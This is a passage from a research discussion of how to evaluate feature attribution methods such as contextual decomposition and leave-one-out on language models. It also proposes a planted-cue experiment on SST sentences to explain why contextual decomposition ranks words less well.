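A comparison can also be unfair because one method removes more of the text than another. This happens in tests that use the scores themselves as probabilities, keeping each word with a probability equal to its score $s_i$. A method with generally higher scores then keeps more words, and it can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct this by raising all of a method's scores for a text of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

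$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the same expected share of words for every method. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.3 and keep 60%, and the order of the words does not change.

On Llama and Mistral models, no method dominated when the test kept the high-scoring words. When the test removed those words, Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method did well. They did not test CD, whose scores can be negative and would first need rescaling. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies a similar control to ordinary deletion, changing the same number of distinct tokens for every method and adding a random baseline of matching size. The deletion studies on CD already removed a fixed number or share of words, so differences in how much text was removed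 cannot explain CD's results.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Planting cues in the data could show why CD ranks words less well than leave-one-out. A researcher would add two kinds of cue to copies of SST sentences: a single invented word that determines the label, and a pair that determines it only when both words appear. The researcher should also add each word of the pair alone to ordinary sentences without changing their labels, as in Bastings and colleagues' protocol, so that neither word becomes a cue by itself. An LSTM trained on the mixture would have to pass the protocol's two checks.

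CD, leave-one-out and SCD, the context-independent variant from Jin and colleagues, would each score every word and the pair. The words of a pair need not be adjacent, because the CD recursion works for any set of positions. Because SCD changes two of CD's rules at once, the comparison also needs a version of CD that adopts only SCD's activation rule. The possible causes lead to different predictions:

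| Main cause of CD's weaker rankings | Single-word cue | Two-word cue |
|---|---|---|
| CD scores leave out interactions | CD finds it as often as leave-one-out | CD ranks both words low but gives the pair a high score |
| The activation rule lets the context distort the scores | CD misses it in some sentences, and the new activation rule corrects this | CD's score for the pair also varies between sentences |
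| Deletion tests favour leave-one-out | CD and leave-one-out find it equally often | CD and leave-one-out find the two words equally often |
| The code marks the wrong position | The word next to the cue scores high | The words next to the cue score high |

Running the usual deletion test on the same network would show whether the earlier gap between CD and leave-one-out appears there. To measure the effect of unnatural text, a researcher could train a second network with random words missing from some of the training sentences and repeat the test. If the gap shrank, unfamiliar inputs would have caused part of it.

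This experiment would also need dozens of trained networks, because CD's results varied widely between networks in the subtraction test. SST sentences average only about 20 words, so the amount of computation should be manageable.
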